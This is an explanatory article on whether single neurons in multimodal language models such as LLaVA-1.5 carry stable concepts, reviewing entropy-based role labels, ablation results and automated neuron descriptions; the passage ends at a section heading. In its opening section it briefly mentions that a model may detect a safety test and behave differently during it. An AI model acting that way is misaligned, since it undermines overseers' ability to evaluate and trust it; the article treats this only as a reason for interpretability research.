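# Do single neurons in multimodal language models carry stable concepts?

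## Multimodal language models and their neurons

A multimodal language model takes images, video or sound as well as text, and answers in text or speech. Like other language models, it consists largely of layers of simple computing units called neurons. Over the past few years, researchers have recorded which pictures and words make single neurons respond, and have used these responses to label neurons as "visual", as "multimodal", or as standing for something specific, such as churches, doughnuts, a culture or an emotion. Researchers disagree about whether such labels are true. For a label to be true, a single neuron among hundreds of thousands would have to carry one meaning and keep it when the picture, the question or the model changes.

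With reliable neuron labels, someone who wanted to know why a model described an X-ray as it did could look up the active neurons to see what the model had detected. An auditor could look for problems that test scores miss. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that two models may give identical answers but compute them differently, one of them by a shortcut that later fails, and that a model may detect a safety test and behave differently during it. An engineer could remove a concept by changing one neuron. If a label is wrong, people who use it to explain or audit the model draw false conclusions, and an engineer who changes the neuron damages whatever it actually contributed to.

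### From picture to word

Most language models that take images have three parts, and *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) still describes this layout as typical. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers), a projector converts those vectors into a format the language model can use, and the language model processes them along with any text to produce its output.

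LLaVA-1.5 is an open model from 2023 that researchers still experiment on, mostly because it is simple. Liu, Li and colleagues built it by connecting CLIP, OpenAI's image encoder, to Vicuna, a chat-tuned version of Meta's language model Llama, with a projector of only two layers (*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). The 7-billion-parameter version has 24 layers in the encoder and 32 in the language model, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026).

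One of the pictures that Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) gave this model in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* shows a stack of pink frosted doughnuts. The software crops the photo to a square and scales it to 336 by 336 pixels, which gives 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 in total, each 14 pixels on a side. The encoder computes one vector per patch using attention, the operation by which one position in the network takes in information from other positions. In the encoder, attention runs in all directions, so the vector for a patch of icing also contains some information about the plate next to it.

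Next comes the projector. In the original LLaVA it was a single matrix multiplication, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, write as

$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v$$

Here $Z_v$ is the set of vectors from the encoder, $W$ is a matrix learned in training, and $H_v$ is the resulting series of visual tokens, which are vectors each as long as the ones the language model uses for words. LLaVA-1.5 places its 576 visual tokens before the tokens of the user's prompt, and the language model then processes them all as a single sequence. Newer models follow the same scheme with different numbers. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes how Qwen2.5-VL puts its patch vectors into the context just like word vectors. Gemma 3 starts from 4,096 patches but averages them down to 256 visual tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Each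 of its tokens therefore covers more of the picture than one of LLaVA's, so saying that a neuron fires on the doughnut patch gives a less precise location in Gemma 3.

Inside the language model, every token has a running vector, the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, write this as

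$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

where $h_i^l$ is the vector of token $i$ after layer $l$, $a$ is the contribution of attention, which moves information between tokens, and $f$ is the contribution of the feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. After the last layer the model takes the vector at the final position, compares it with one stored vector per vocabulary entry, and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. LLaVA's vocabulary splits "doughnuts" into four pieces, "d", "ough", "n" and "uts", so the model needs four rounds to produce the word.

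Neo and colleagues studied how information about an object, such as the doughnut, gets from the image patches to that final position. In 4,318 photos, they replaced chosen visual tokens with an average vector and asked LLaVA-1.5 for a description before and after. When they replaced only the tokens lying on an object (about 13 on average), the model stopped mentioning the object in 33% of the cases where it had mentioned it before. When they also replaced the ring of tokens around the object, the figure rose to 72%. So most of the information about an object is in the tokens that lie on it, with some in the tokens around it. Blocking attention between tokens suggested that the final position collects this information in the middle and late layers.

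The route from image to answer also depends on the question. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-VL-4B on pairs of pictures with the same question and copied internal vectors from one run into the other. After they swapped the vectors of all the text tokens, the model's naming of objects in natural photos still followed the image tokens 97% of the time. For spatial relations, such as left or right of something, 91% of answers followed the swapped text tokens. The final position apparently takes an object's identity straight from the image tokens, whereas information about spatial relations first passes into the tokens of the question. When the prompt offered a fixed list of answers, part of the object information also passed through the text. The tokens at which to look for the neuron behind a caption word can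 therefore depend on how the prompt is phrased.

Developers usually train the language model before connecting it to an image encoder. For LLaVA, Liu and colleagues first trained only the projection matrix, on 595,000 image-text pairs, and then trained the projection and the language model together. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) kept three language models unchanged and trained only the projector between each of them and three image encoders. The neurons in those language models had therefore been trained only on text, yet the combinations produced reasonable captions, though weaker ones than an off-the-shelf model. Krojer and colleagues then compared visual tokens with the internal vectors that sentences produce. The visual token for a patch of a building, for example, was closest to the vector for "stories" in a phrase about a building with many stories. Across 15 models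 and all layers, GPT-5 judged that 68% of visual tokens had a sensible match. If a patch of a building lands near the vectors for words about buildings, a neuron that responds to those words may also respond to the patch, even if it was never trained on images.

### What a neuron is

Strictly speaking, a neuron is one hidden unit of a feed-forward network. In older transformers each unit had one set of input weights and one set of output weights. Most current models use a gated design called SwiGLU, which *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) proposed and which *Prox* (2026) still ranks as the most widely adopted of its kind, with Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as examples. A SwiGLU neuron has three weight vectors, each as long as the residual stream. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, define its activation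 as

$$a = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,\times\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $x$ is the residual stream at one token, after rescaling. Swish is a curve that stays close to zero for negative $z$ and approaches $z$ itself for large positive $z$. The neuron then adds $a \cdot w_{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream, and $w_{\text{out}}$ is its output vector.

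Suppose, for example, that the gate product is 3 and the input product is 2. Swish(3) is about 2.86, so the activation is about 5.7, and the neuron adds 5.7 times its output vector to the residual stream. If the input product is −2 instead, the activation is about −5.7 and the neuron subtracts the same amount. If the gate product is −3, Swish gives about −0.14, so the activation is small for either input product. The output vector is fixed after training, so a neuron can only push the residual stream forwards or backwards along one line, by an amount that varies from token to token.

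Definitions from older networks do not fit negative activations. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, count a neuron as having fired when its activation is positive. For a SwiGLU neuron, this excludes an activation of −5.7, which changes the residual stream as much as one of +5.7. The term "activation" is also ambiguous. Xu and colleagues record the output of the activation function, which in a gated network is, read literally, the Swish factor alone, before the multiplication. A neuron with a Swish factor of 2.86 and an input product near zero would look very active on this measure while adding almost nothing to the stream. *Prox* avoids the problem by giving the two quantities different names, but many papers do not specify which one the term refers to.

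LLaVA-1.5 7B has 11,008 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 352,256 in total. Each neuron has one activation per token, so a single photo produces about 203 million activations, not counting the text prompt. That is too many to read individually, so every label is based on some summary of them, and much of the disagreement over neurons is about these summaries.

### Other things that papers call neurons

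Some papers use "neuron" more loosely, to mean a single coordinate of the residual stream, a row or column of a weight matrix, a channel inside an attention head, or a feature of a sparse autoencoder (a small extra network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of learned directions). The "multimodal neurons" that OpenAI researchers described in 2021 are in CLIP, an image encoder that produces no text. These results cannot be combined to work out what share of "neurons" stand for a concept, as the residual stream shows.

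In a residual stream with only two coordinates, a church might add (1, 0) and a car (0, 1). The first coordinate would then look like a perfect church neuron. If we rotate the whole space by 45 degrees, and rotate every weight matrix that reads from the stream or adds to it to compensate, a church now adds (0.71, 0.71) and a car (−0.71, 0.71). The first coordinate is positive for a church and negative for a car, and the second responds equally to both, so neither responds only to churches. The model still gives exactly the same output for every input, so the number of church neurons depends on a choice of axes that doesn't affect the model's behavior.

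Rotating the hidden units of a feed-forward network in this way would change the result, because Swish acts on each unit separately. Barez and colleagues therefore say that the hidden units have a privileged basis and the residual stream does not. Training can still make some residual-stream coordinates more meaningful than others, but the architecture doesn't require it. So if one team finds that 5% of residual-stream coordinates respond to a single concept and another finds the same for 5% of feed-forward neurons, the matching percentages are a coincidence.

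The other uses also have problems. With a sparse autoencoder, the researcher chooses the number of features, so a percentage of features partly reflects that choice. Feldhus and Kopf accordingly distinguish components of the model, such as neurons, from abstractions learned from it afterwards. A column of a weight matrix is only one of the three weight vectors that make up a gated neuron. Gerstner and Schütze note that flipping the signs of both $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ leaves a neuron's behaviour unchanged, so the sign of an output vector means nothing by itself. For example, a neuron whose output vector points towards "church" may add or subtract "church".

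### Concepts and roles

Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that is identifiable across different contexts. For example, "financial institution" is the same concept in a sentence about mortgages and in a sentence about a robbery. A neuron that responds to the letters "bank" whether the text is about money or a river has picked up a string of characters rather than a concept. Under this definition, a concept does not need a human name, since a network might group things in ways that no language has a word for. Feldhus and Kopf want concepts to be understandable to people. This narrower definition is the relevant one for neuron labels, because a label is an English phrase. In that setting, a concept is a specific meaning that recurs across inputs, such as "church" or "anger".

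A role is much less specific than a concept. It is a statistical preference for a kind of input, such as images or medical pictures, and does not specify a meaning. Xu and colleagues assign a role when they call a neuron visual, text or multimodal, depending on whether it responds strongly to visual tokens, word tokens or both. They make a claim about a concept when they find that a neuron responds to the doughnuts in the photo and also to the pieces of the word "doughnuts" in the caption.

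Strong evidence for a neuron's role can still leave its concept unclear. One multimodal neuron in the same study was active on image regions showing zebras and on the words "walking", "running", "interacting" and "standing". Few would dispute that this neuron is multimodal. Xu and colleagues read its concept as an abstract state, but "animals" or "living things doing something" fits about as well. Counting multimodal neurons therefore doesn't establish how many carry concepts, though papers easily conflate the two counts.

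### Four tests for a label

The claim that a neuron stands for cars combines four claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that the neuron responds more to cars than to other things, that it responds only to cars, that the model uses it for cars, and that all of this holds on new inputs.

Suppose a neuron fires on every car photo in a dataset and hardly ever on the other photos, which show kitchens, beaches and dogs. The neuron is clearly selective, but if every car in the dataset is on a road and every road has a car on it, the neuron could be responding to asphalt instead of cars. More photos from the same source would not help, but a photo of an empty road or of a car in a showroom would. Xu and colleagues met a mild version of this problem when they used GPT-4o to label neurons. Given five photos that strongly activated one neuron, all of interiors, GPT-4o labelled it "indoor settings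 or rooms". When the photos also showed which patches had the high activations, the label changed to lamps. Such highlighting is a real improvement, but the encoder mixes information between neighbouring patches, so some of the model's information about a car will be in the patches of road beneath it.

Even if the showroom cars activate the neuron and the empty roads do not, it may also respond to other things. Selectivity compares averages, which can mislead when a concept is rare. Suppose the neuron fires on 90% of photos with a car and 1% of photos without one, and that 100 out of 10,000 photos contain a car. It will fire on 90 photos with a car and 99 without, so more than half of the photos that activate it contain no car. If those 99 show tennis rackets and wedding cakes, for example, the neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated concepts. Polysemantic neurons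 are common in language models. A leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

A neuron that responds only to cars would pass both of these tests, but the model might still not use it to write the word "car". Its output vector might affect only punctuation, or a hundred other neurons might do the same job. Gerstner and Schütze compared input and output weights in 12 language models and found that neurons in the early and middle layers tend to strengthen the direction they respond to, while those in later layers tend more towards removing it. A late neuron that responds to cars could therefore make "car" less likely.

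Conversely, a neuron could raise the probability of a word without responding specifically to the object it names. In training data where roads usually come with cars, a model could learn a neuron that responds to roads and raises the probability of "car". Increasing this neuron's activation would produce captions full of cars, so a researcher might conclude that it was a car neuron, although it would respond just as strongly to an empty road. Researchers have to change a neuron's activation and watch the output to find out what it contributes, but the result can still mislead them. When Salazar and colleagues blocked the route by which a model normally recognised objects, it could still answer correctly by using another route. So if a caption stays the same after a neuron is switched off, the model may still have been using that neuron before.

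The last test is whether the concept holds on new inputs. Our car neuron might pass the first three tests on photographs but fail on line drawings or the written word "car". It might behave as labelled when the prompt asks for a caption but differently when the prompt offers four answers to choose from, since that change alone substantially altered the flow of information in Qwen3-VL. It might also come to represent something else after a hospital fine-tunes the model on X-rays. No finite set of trials can rule out every such failure, so a claim that a neuron's concept is stable means little unless it specifies the range of inputs, tasks and models tested.

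## Roles and concepts read from what makes a neuron fire

The most common way to label a neuron is to run the model on thousands of inputs, find the ones that activate the neuron most, and name the neuron after what they have in common. Researchers assign both roles, such as "visual" or "medical", and concepts this way. These labels don't show what the neuron contributes to the answer, so researchers often switch off the labelled neurons and measure how much worse the model performs.

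### Roles from firing rates

A popular method for assigning roles comes from research on text-only models. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, looked for neurons that are active mainly in one language. They ran models including Meta's LLaMA-2 on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia articles per language and recorded how often each neuron fired, as a fraction of each language's tokens. They counted a neuron as firing if the output of its activation function was above zero.

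If $p_k$ is a neuron's firing rate in language $k$, its score is

$$p'_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}, \qquad H = -\sum_k p'_k \ln p'_k$$

The first step rescales the rates so that they add up to 1. The second computes their entropy, which measures how evenly they are spread. $H$ is zero for a neuron that fires in only one language, and it is highest for a neuron that fires equally often in all of them. The formula works just as well for kinds of image. Here it is for three made-up neurons:

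| Neuron | Medical | Satellite | Documents | Driving | Everyday | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly medical | 60% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0.91 |
| Even | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 1.61 |
| Medical and satellite | 60% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.69 |

The rates of the mostly medical neuron add up to 0.8, so its rescaled rates are 0.75 for medical images and 0.0625 for each of the others. Its entropy is −0.75 ln 0.75 − 4 × 0.0625 ln 0.0625, or about 0.91. The even neuron has a rescaled rate of 0.2 everywhere, so its entropy is ln 5, or about 1.61.

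The neuron that responds equally to medical and satellite images has the lowest entropy, so the score ranks it as more specific than the mostly medical neuron. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) notes that a neuron shared by several languages still counts as specific to them if its entropy is low enough. *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) avoids this by measuring the gap between a neuron's strongest and second-strongest responses to different cultures. The medical-and-satellite neuron would score zero on a measure like that.

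Tang and colleagues labelled the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy as language-specific. Entropy ignores how often a neuron fires overall (rates of 0.6% and 0.05% would give 0.91 again), so they also required a high firing rate in at least one language, with a minimum of 51.5% for the largest LLaMA-2. A rule that takes the bottom 1% will always find some neurons, even if the seven "languages" are random piles of articles in a single language. The number of neurons selected is therefore not evidence that specialized neurons exist, and that evidence has to come from switching them off.

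GPT-4 rated the largest LLaMA-2's French answers at 4.19 out of 10 on average. The rating fell to 2.50 after Tang and colleagues switched off the French neurons, but was 4.22 after they switched off random neurons. Switching off the French neurons lowered the rating for Chinese answers much less, from 4.30 to 3.69. But the rating for Spanish answers fell from 3.51 to 2.29, so the "French" neurons are evidently important for Spanish too.

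Chinese and Japanese also affected each other, and they shared about a quarter of their neurons. Tang and colleagues suspect this is because the two languages share characters. If they are right, some of these neurons respond to a writing system rather than a language. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) uses the same entropy score, and its title favors the script explanation. A neuron can respond selectively to one of the categories a researcher chose even when those categories are the wrong ones.

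### Medical neurons, driving neurons

In *MMNeuron*, Huo, Yan and colleagues (2024) extended the entropy score to multimodal models, with subject areas in place of languages. They used five sets of questions about images, covering everyday photos, medical images, documents, driving scenes, and satellite or aerial pictures. They tested LLaVA-NeXT (a successor to LLaVA-1.5) and InstructBLIP, which passes the image through an extra module called a Q-Former before it reaches the language model. They searched every part of each model separately, so some of their "neurons" are units in the image encoder, the projector or the Q-Former.

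Huo and colleagues again took the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. In the language model of LLaVA-NeXT, this gave 2,120 neurons for satellite images but only 423 for documents. They take a high count as a sign that a domain is demanding for the model, because a model with well-generalized features should need fewer specialized neurons. Tang and colleagues had made a similar argument about LLaMA-2, which was trained mostly on English and had only 836 English neurons, against 5,000 to 6,000 for most other languages. Both explanations are reasonable guesses, but neither team tested them.

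The next table gives the scores on each domain before and after Huo and colleagues switched off that domain's own neurons.

| Domain | LLaVA-NeXT: intact | Language-model neurons off | All modules' neurons off | InstructBLIP: intact | Language-model neurons off | All modules' neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 74.9 | 75.7 | 73.5 | 66.1 | 67.1 | 68.6 |
| Medical | 34.4 | 34.5 | 34.5 | 28.1 | 32.6 | 30.9 |
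| Driving | 20.6 | 24.2 | 24.2 | 20.6 | 24.2 | 18.0 |
| Satellite | 42.5 | 41.0 | 38.5 | 34.7 | 35.5 | 33.6 |
| Documents | 59.2 | 59.0 | 57.0 | 24.0 | 24.4 | 23.8 |

The largest fall is 4.0 points, for satellite images in LLaVA-NeXT. Huo and colleagues report a change of at most 10% in their abstract, which roughly matches a fall of 4.0 points from 42.5. When only the language model's domain neurons are removed, the largest fall is 1.5 points, and InstructBLIP did better in all five domains without them.

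Even these small differences may not come from switching off the neurons. Huo and colleagues measured how far the vectors in the model's last layer moved when they did so. For the domain neurons in LLaVA-NeXT's projector, the shift was 0.0%, yet the driving score rose from 20.6 to 24.2. Since the score can move by 3.6 points without a measured shift in the last layer, a fall of 4.0 points is weak evidence that the neurons matter. The accuracy table also has no row for random neurons, so we can't tell whether switching off any other group of the same size would have changed the scores as much.

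Huo and colleagues conclude that the two models fail to make full use of domain-specific information, because switching off the domain neurons changes the last layer a lot (by 17% to 50% in LLaVA-NeXT) but hardly changes the answers. In LLaVA-NeXT, however, that whole change comes from units in the image encoder. Switching off the domain neurons in its language model changed the last layer by 0.1% at most, while switching off random units across all the modules changed it by 8% to 33%. A simpler reading is that these language-model neurons fire mostly on one domain and that the model barely needs them.

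### Speech neurons that the model needs for text

A few months later, in *MINER*, an overlapping team (Huang, Huo and colleagues, 2024) used a different method to look for "modality-specific" neurons in two Alibaba models, Qwen2-VL for images and video and Qwen2-Audio for sound. They sorted the tokens of each input into text, image, video, audio and "special" tokens, which are markers and placeholders the software inserts. For each neuron and each kind of token, they computed up to five numbers: how often the neuron fired, its average activation, its highest activation, and two averages that give more weight to tokens with more attention. They combined these into an importance score and set the outputs of the top 2% of neurons to zero.

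This did far more damage than *MMNeuron* had. In the worst cases, Qwen2-VL's average score over several benchmarks fell from 0.56 to 0.24, and Qwen2-Audio's fell from 0.69 to 0.31. Huang and colleagues repeated the selection with every combination of their datasets, and the least damaging mask (the set of neurons switched off) lowered Qwen2-VL's score only to 0.51.

As a control, random masks that also covered 2% of neurons left the model's score at 0.89 or 0.90, compared with 0.90 for the intact model, apparently on a benchmark of questions about text in images. So the selected neurons matter more than random ones in at least some versions of the method. The same table lists 40 masks built with different combinations of importance numbers and selection rules. One lowered the score to 0.17, but 37 left it at 0.80 or higher. Masks based on firing rate alone, which is all the entropy score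 uses, never lowered it below 0.88.

If a neuron is specific to speech, removing it should not hurt the model's performance when there is no speech. We can check this in the tables for Qwen2-Audio, which cover a text-only exam (MMLU), the transcription of recorded speech (LibriSpeech) and the recognition of sounds such as coughs and laughter (VocalSound).

| Data used to pick the neurons | Text exam | Speech transcription | Coughs and laughter |
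|---|---|---|---|
| None switched off | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Text exam | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Speech | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Coughs and laughter | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.19 |

Removing the neurons selected using speech alone cuts the text exam score to 0.01 but leaves most of the model's speech transcription ability intact. Transcription suffers most when the neurons selected using written exam questions are removed. This is close to the opposite of what "modality-specific" suggests. The exam is multiple choice with four options, so guessing would score about 0.25. A score of 0.01 suggests that the model no longer produces usable answers, perhaps because the removed neurons help with something as basic as replying in the right format.

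Part of the explanation is how Huang and colleagues built the masks. By default, a mask combines the neurons chosen for text, special and audio tokens. Every LibriSpeech sample includes a written instruction to transcribe the recording, so the "speech" mask contains neurons that responded strongly to that instruction. The tables therefore can't show the effect of removing only the neurons chosen for audio tokens. Huang and colleagues switched off text, image and special neurons separately in Qwen2-VL, but they measured the effect on image captions, not on a task without images.

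The selection method also has a problem, because the importance score ranks neurons by how active they are on one kind of token without subtracting their activity on the others. A neuron that responds strongly to everything would come near the top of every list, and Huang and colleagues note that the lists overlap. They found neurons that the model needs, which doesn't establish that those neurons belong to a modality.

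This also helps to explain why the two teams disagree about firing rates. When Tang and colleagues used average activations instead, the neurons they found separated the languages less cleanly. Huang and colleagues found firing rates to be one of the weaker guides. But Tang and colleagues wanted the damage to stay within one language, while Huang and colleagues wanted as much damage as possible.

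### Roles from the strongest responses

The entropy score uses every token in a dataset, whereas Xu and colleagues looked only at the inputs that activated each neuron most. They ran LLaVA-1.5 on 23,000 photos with detailed descriptions, all from the model's training data, and kept the top 50 samples for each neuron, or about 0.2%.

They then checked each of the 50 samples against two thresholds. A sample is "visual-activated" if more than four visual tokens have an activation above 2, and "text-activated" if more than two text tokens have an activation above 3. Activations are apparently scaled so that the neuron's own maximum is 10. Samples that pass only the visual threshold count as visual, those that pass only the text threshold as text, those that pass both as multimodal, and those that pass neither as unknown. The neuron's probability of belonging to each class is the share of its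 50 samples in that class.

Most neurons were mixtures. The table shows how many had a probability above 80% for one class in LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL 2.5. Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis on InternVL 2.5, a newer model with 458,752 neurons.

| Class with more than 80% of samples | LLaVA-1.5 7B | InternVL 2.5 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 5.4% | 8.6% |
| Text | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Multimodal | 5.5% | 3.5% |
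| Unknown | 5.7% | 12.8% |
| No class above 80% | about 69% | about 70% |

In both models, about seven neurons in ten have no clear role by this standard. If we also leave out the unknown class, only a quarter of LLaVA-1.5's neurons are clearly visual, text or multimodal. Xu and colleagues also assign every neuron to its most likely class. A neuron with 20 visual, 5 text, 15 multimodal and 10 unknown samples would then count as visual, even though it responds strongly to text in 20 of its 50 top samples.

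The percentages depend on the thresholds. If the visual threshold were higher, some visual samples would become unknown and some multimodal samples would become text samples, without any change in the model. Xu and colleagues report results for only one set of thresholds, so it is hard to know how much the percentages would change with others.

Counting tokens also favors concepts that span more tokens. A neuron that responds to all four tokens of "doughnuts" passes the text threshold after a single mention. A neuron for men needs three mentions in the same description, because "man" is one token. A neuron that responds at its maximum strength to a bird covering four patches fails the visual threshold, which is five patches. If it also responds to only one word in the description, the sample counts as unknown. Some unknown neurons may therefore be among the most selective in the model.

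Thresholds also complicate the comparison between the two models. Xu and colleagues suggest that InternVL 2.5 has more visual and fewer text neurons because its developers emphasized visual data more. They may be right, but differences in how the models split descriptions into tokens, or in how sharply their activations peak, could also affect the shares.

*NeuPAT* (2026), a newer method for training language models on images without spoiling their language skills, puts about 45% of neurons in a "shared" class that responds strongly to both text and images. It classes about 20% as language neurons, 20% as neurons to adapt for multimodal input, and 15% as a weakly active reserve. *NeuPAT* assigns every neuron to a class and uses the classes to decide which neurons to retrain. Its 45% and the 5.5% from Xu and colleagues can both be correct because they measure different things, so neither is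 the definitive share of multimodal neurons.

Xu and colleagues then looked at which layers contain the top 3% of neurons for each class. In both LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL 2.5, visual and text neurons were most common in the early and middle layers, and multimodal neurons in the late layers. They take this to mean that the model first processes images and text separately and then combines them. This fits other researchers' findings on how information moves between tokens, but so far it is inferred only from where the neurons are.

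Other selection methods find modality neurons in different layers. Huang and colleagues found most of theirs in the early layers of the Qwen2 models, with a few in the last layers, and took this as a sign that modalities come together early. *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split* (2026) selects neurons by how much they contribute to the output when the model gets only text, only an image, or both. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, it finds modality-specific neurons mainly in the deeper layers, whereas Xu and colleagues found them in the early layers of the same model. Selecting by contribution to the output probably favours late layers, because neurons there act on the residual stream just before the model predicts the next word. A statement such as "visual neurons are in the early layers" should include the selection method.

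### Are the unknown neurons useless?

Xu and colleagues suggest that unknown neurons may be redundant and poorly trained. To test this, they removed these neurons from LLaVA-1.5 and had GPT-4 grade the model's answers to 1,000 questions about photos. For comparison, they removed the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Share of neurons removed | Accuracy without unknown neurons | Accuracy without random neurons |
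|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| 3.2% | 64.1% | 62.9% |
| 6.4% | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| 10.2% | 60.3% | 55.9% |
| 14.6% | 58.9% | 54.3% |

Removing the unknown neurons lowers accuracy less than removing random ones, but at every step the loss is more than half as large. With 6.4% of neurons removed, for example, accuracy falls by 4.3 points for unknown neurons and 7.9 points for random ones. That is a large drop for neurons that supposedly respond to nothing, and it fits the suspicion that some of them respond strongly to very few tokens.

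This is the study's most informative test of a role label because it has a random control, but it covers only the unknown class. Xu and colleagues did not remove the visual neurons to see whether the model could still handle text, or the text neurons to see whether it could still recognize objects. Their only evidence for those roles is when the neurons fire.

### From examples to a description

Assigning a neuron a role such as "visual" requires only counting, but assigning it a concept requires describing what activates it, which no one can do by hand for a whole model. Automated description goes back to OpenAI researchers (Bills and colleagues, 2023), whose work Feldhus and Kopf regard as the starting point for a line of research. As *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) recounts, they had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older text model. They gave GPT-4 five short passages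 that strongly activated a neuron, and it wrote a description. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations on other text from the description alone. The closer the predictions were to the real activations, the higher the description scored. Only about 1,000 neurons, or 0.33%, reached a score of 0.8 out of 1.

Xu and colleagues adapted this procedure to images. For each neuron, they took five of its 20 strongest samples, those ranked 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17. For visual and multimodal neurons, they gave GPT-4o the images with the active patches highlighted. For text and multimodal neurons, they gave it the image descriptions as lists of tokens, each with an activation from 0 to 10. They also included eight worked examples in the prompt and asked for a one-sentence summary of what the neuron responds to.

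Xu and colleagues then predicted the activations from this sentence. GPT-4o could do this for text but was poor at locating things in pictures, so for pictures they used Grounded SAM 2, which outlines whatever object a text prompt names. If the description is "things related to lamps", the system outlines the lamps. Every patch inside the outline gets a predicted activation of 1, and all other patches get 0.

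The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted activations $x_i$ and the real ones $y_i$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages. It is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if there is no linear relation between them. Xu and colleagues computed it over visual tokens for visual neurons and over text tokens for text neurons, and averaged the two for multimodal neurons.

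They scored 800 neurons of each class, all with a clear role. The average scores were 0.160 for visual neurons, 0.240 for text neurons and 0.235 for multimodal neurons. In InternVL 2.5 they were even lower, at 0.148, 0.194 and 0.185 respectively.

These correlations are weak. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation that the prediction accounts for, so a description that scores 0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variation in its neuron's activations, and one that scores 0.24 accounts for just under 6%.

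Suppose a photo is divided into 576 patches. A neuron is equally active on 20 of them and silent elsewhere, and the system outlines a lamp that covers 60. If 7 of the 20 active patches lie on the lamp, the correlation is about 0.15. Chance would put about 2 there, so the description has captured something real, but most of the neuron's activity is elsewhere in the photo.

A correct description can still get a mediocre score. If all 20 active patches lie on the lamp, the correlation is only 0.56, because the neuron doesn't fire on the other 40 patches of the lamp. Perhaps it responds to lampshades. Grounded SAM 2 can also miss a lamp or outline the wrong thing, and its predictions are all or nothing, whereas real activations vary in strength. A low score therefore shows that this description, run through this system, predicts the activations badly, not that the neuron has no concept.

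For the same reason, we can't conclude from the scores of 0.160 and 0.240 that visual neurons are harder to describe than text neurons. An outlining system produced the predictions for images, and a language model produced those for text. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), which studies automated descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features, reports that choices in the procedure account for most of the variation in such scores.

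The examples that Xu and colleagues show are much better than average. A visual neuron in layer 2, described as "scenes depicting groups of people gathered together", scores 0.66 and 0.62 on two photos. Another in layer 16, described as "words related to roads, pathways, or walkways", scores 0.60 and 0.51. Roads fit the photos, but the description is false because the neuron hardly responds to words. GPT-4o may have copied the phrasing from a worked example in the prompt about "words related to suits and ties".

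### What the scores leave out

Xu and colleagues scored the descriptions on the samples ranked 3, 7, 11, 15 and 19, which GPT-4o had not seen. That rules out the crudest kind of overfitting, but these samples come from the same top 20 out of 23,000. Suppose a neuron's 20 strongest samples all show churches, but it also responds about half as strongly to thousands of photos of castles, town halls and railway stations. "Churches" would score well on this test, even though most of the photos that activate the neuron contain no church. *NeuronScope* (2026), which describes neurons in text models, computes the same correlation over a separate validation set. A later section covers how well descriptions hold up outside the top samples.

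A description can also get part of its score without being right about the neuron. To test how much the choice of samples mattered, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o write descriptions from five samples picked at random from all 23,000. Most random samples would activate a selective neuron weakly or not at all, so GPT-4o had much less evidence of what the neuron responds to.

| Neurons in LLaVA-1.5 | Description from top samples | Description from random samples |
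|---|---|---|
| Visual | 0.160 | 0.140 |
| Text | 0.240 | 0.149 |
| Multimodal | 0.235 | 0.175 |

Xu and colleagues take the higher scores in the first column as support for using the top samples. The gain is substantial for text neurons but only 0.02 for visual neurons, so the photos that activated a visual neuron most led to descriptions hardly better than those from random photos. One possible reason is that the random photos came with their activations highlighted, so they carried some information about the neuron. Many descriptions may also name whatever is prominent in photos generally, such as people or tables, and visual neurons may tend to be more active on prominent things.

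The obvious control would be to make predictions with no description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), a study of shortcuts in the data used for such scores, includes a control like this for text models, in which the same predictor is trained with the description left blank. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) made a similar comparison for a related task, where a language model uses an explanation to predict another model's answers, and found that the explanations helped only a little. For text neurons in LLaVA-1.5, GPT-4o could plausibly achieve part of the 0.240 just by guessing that nouns activate neurons more often than commas do. Without a blank control, no one knows how much of it comes from the description.

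### Adding pictures that should not match

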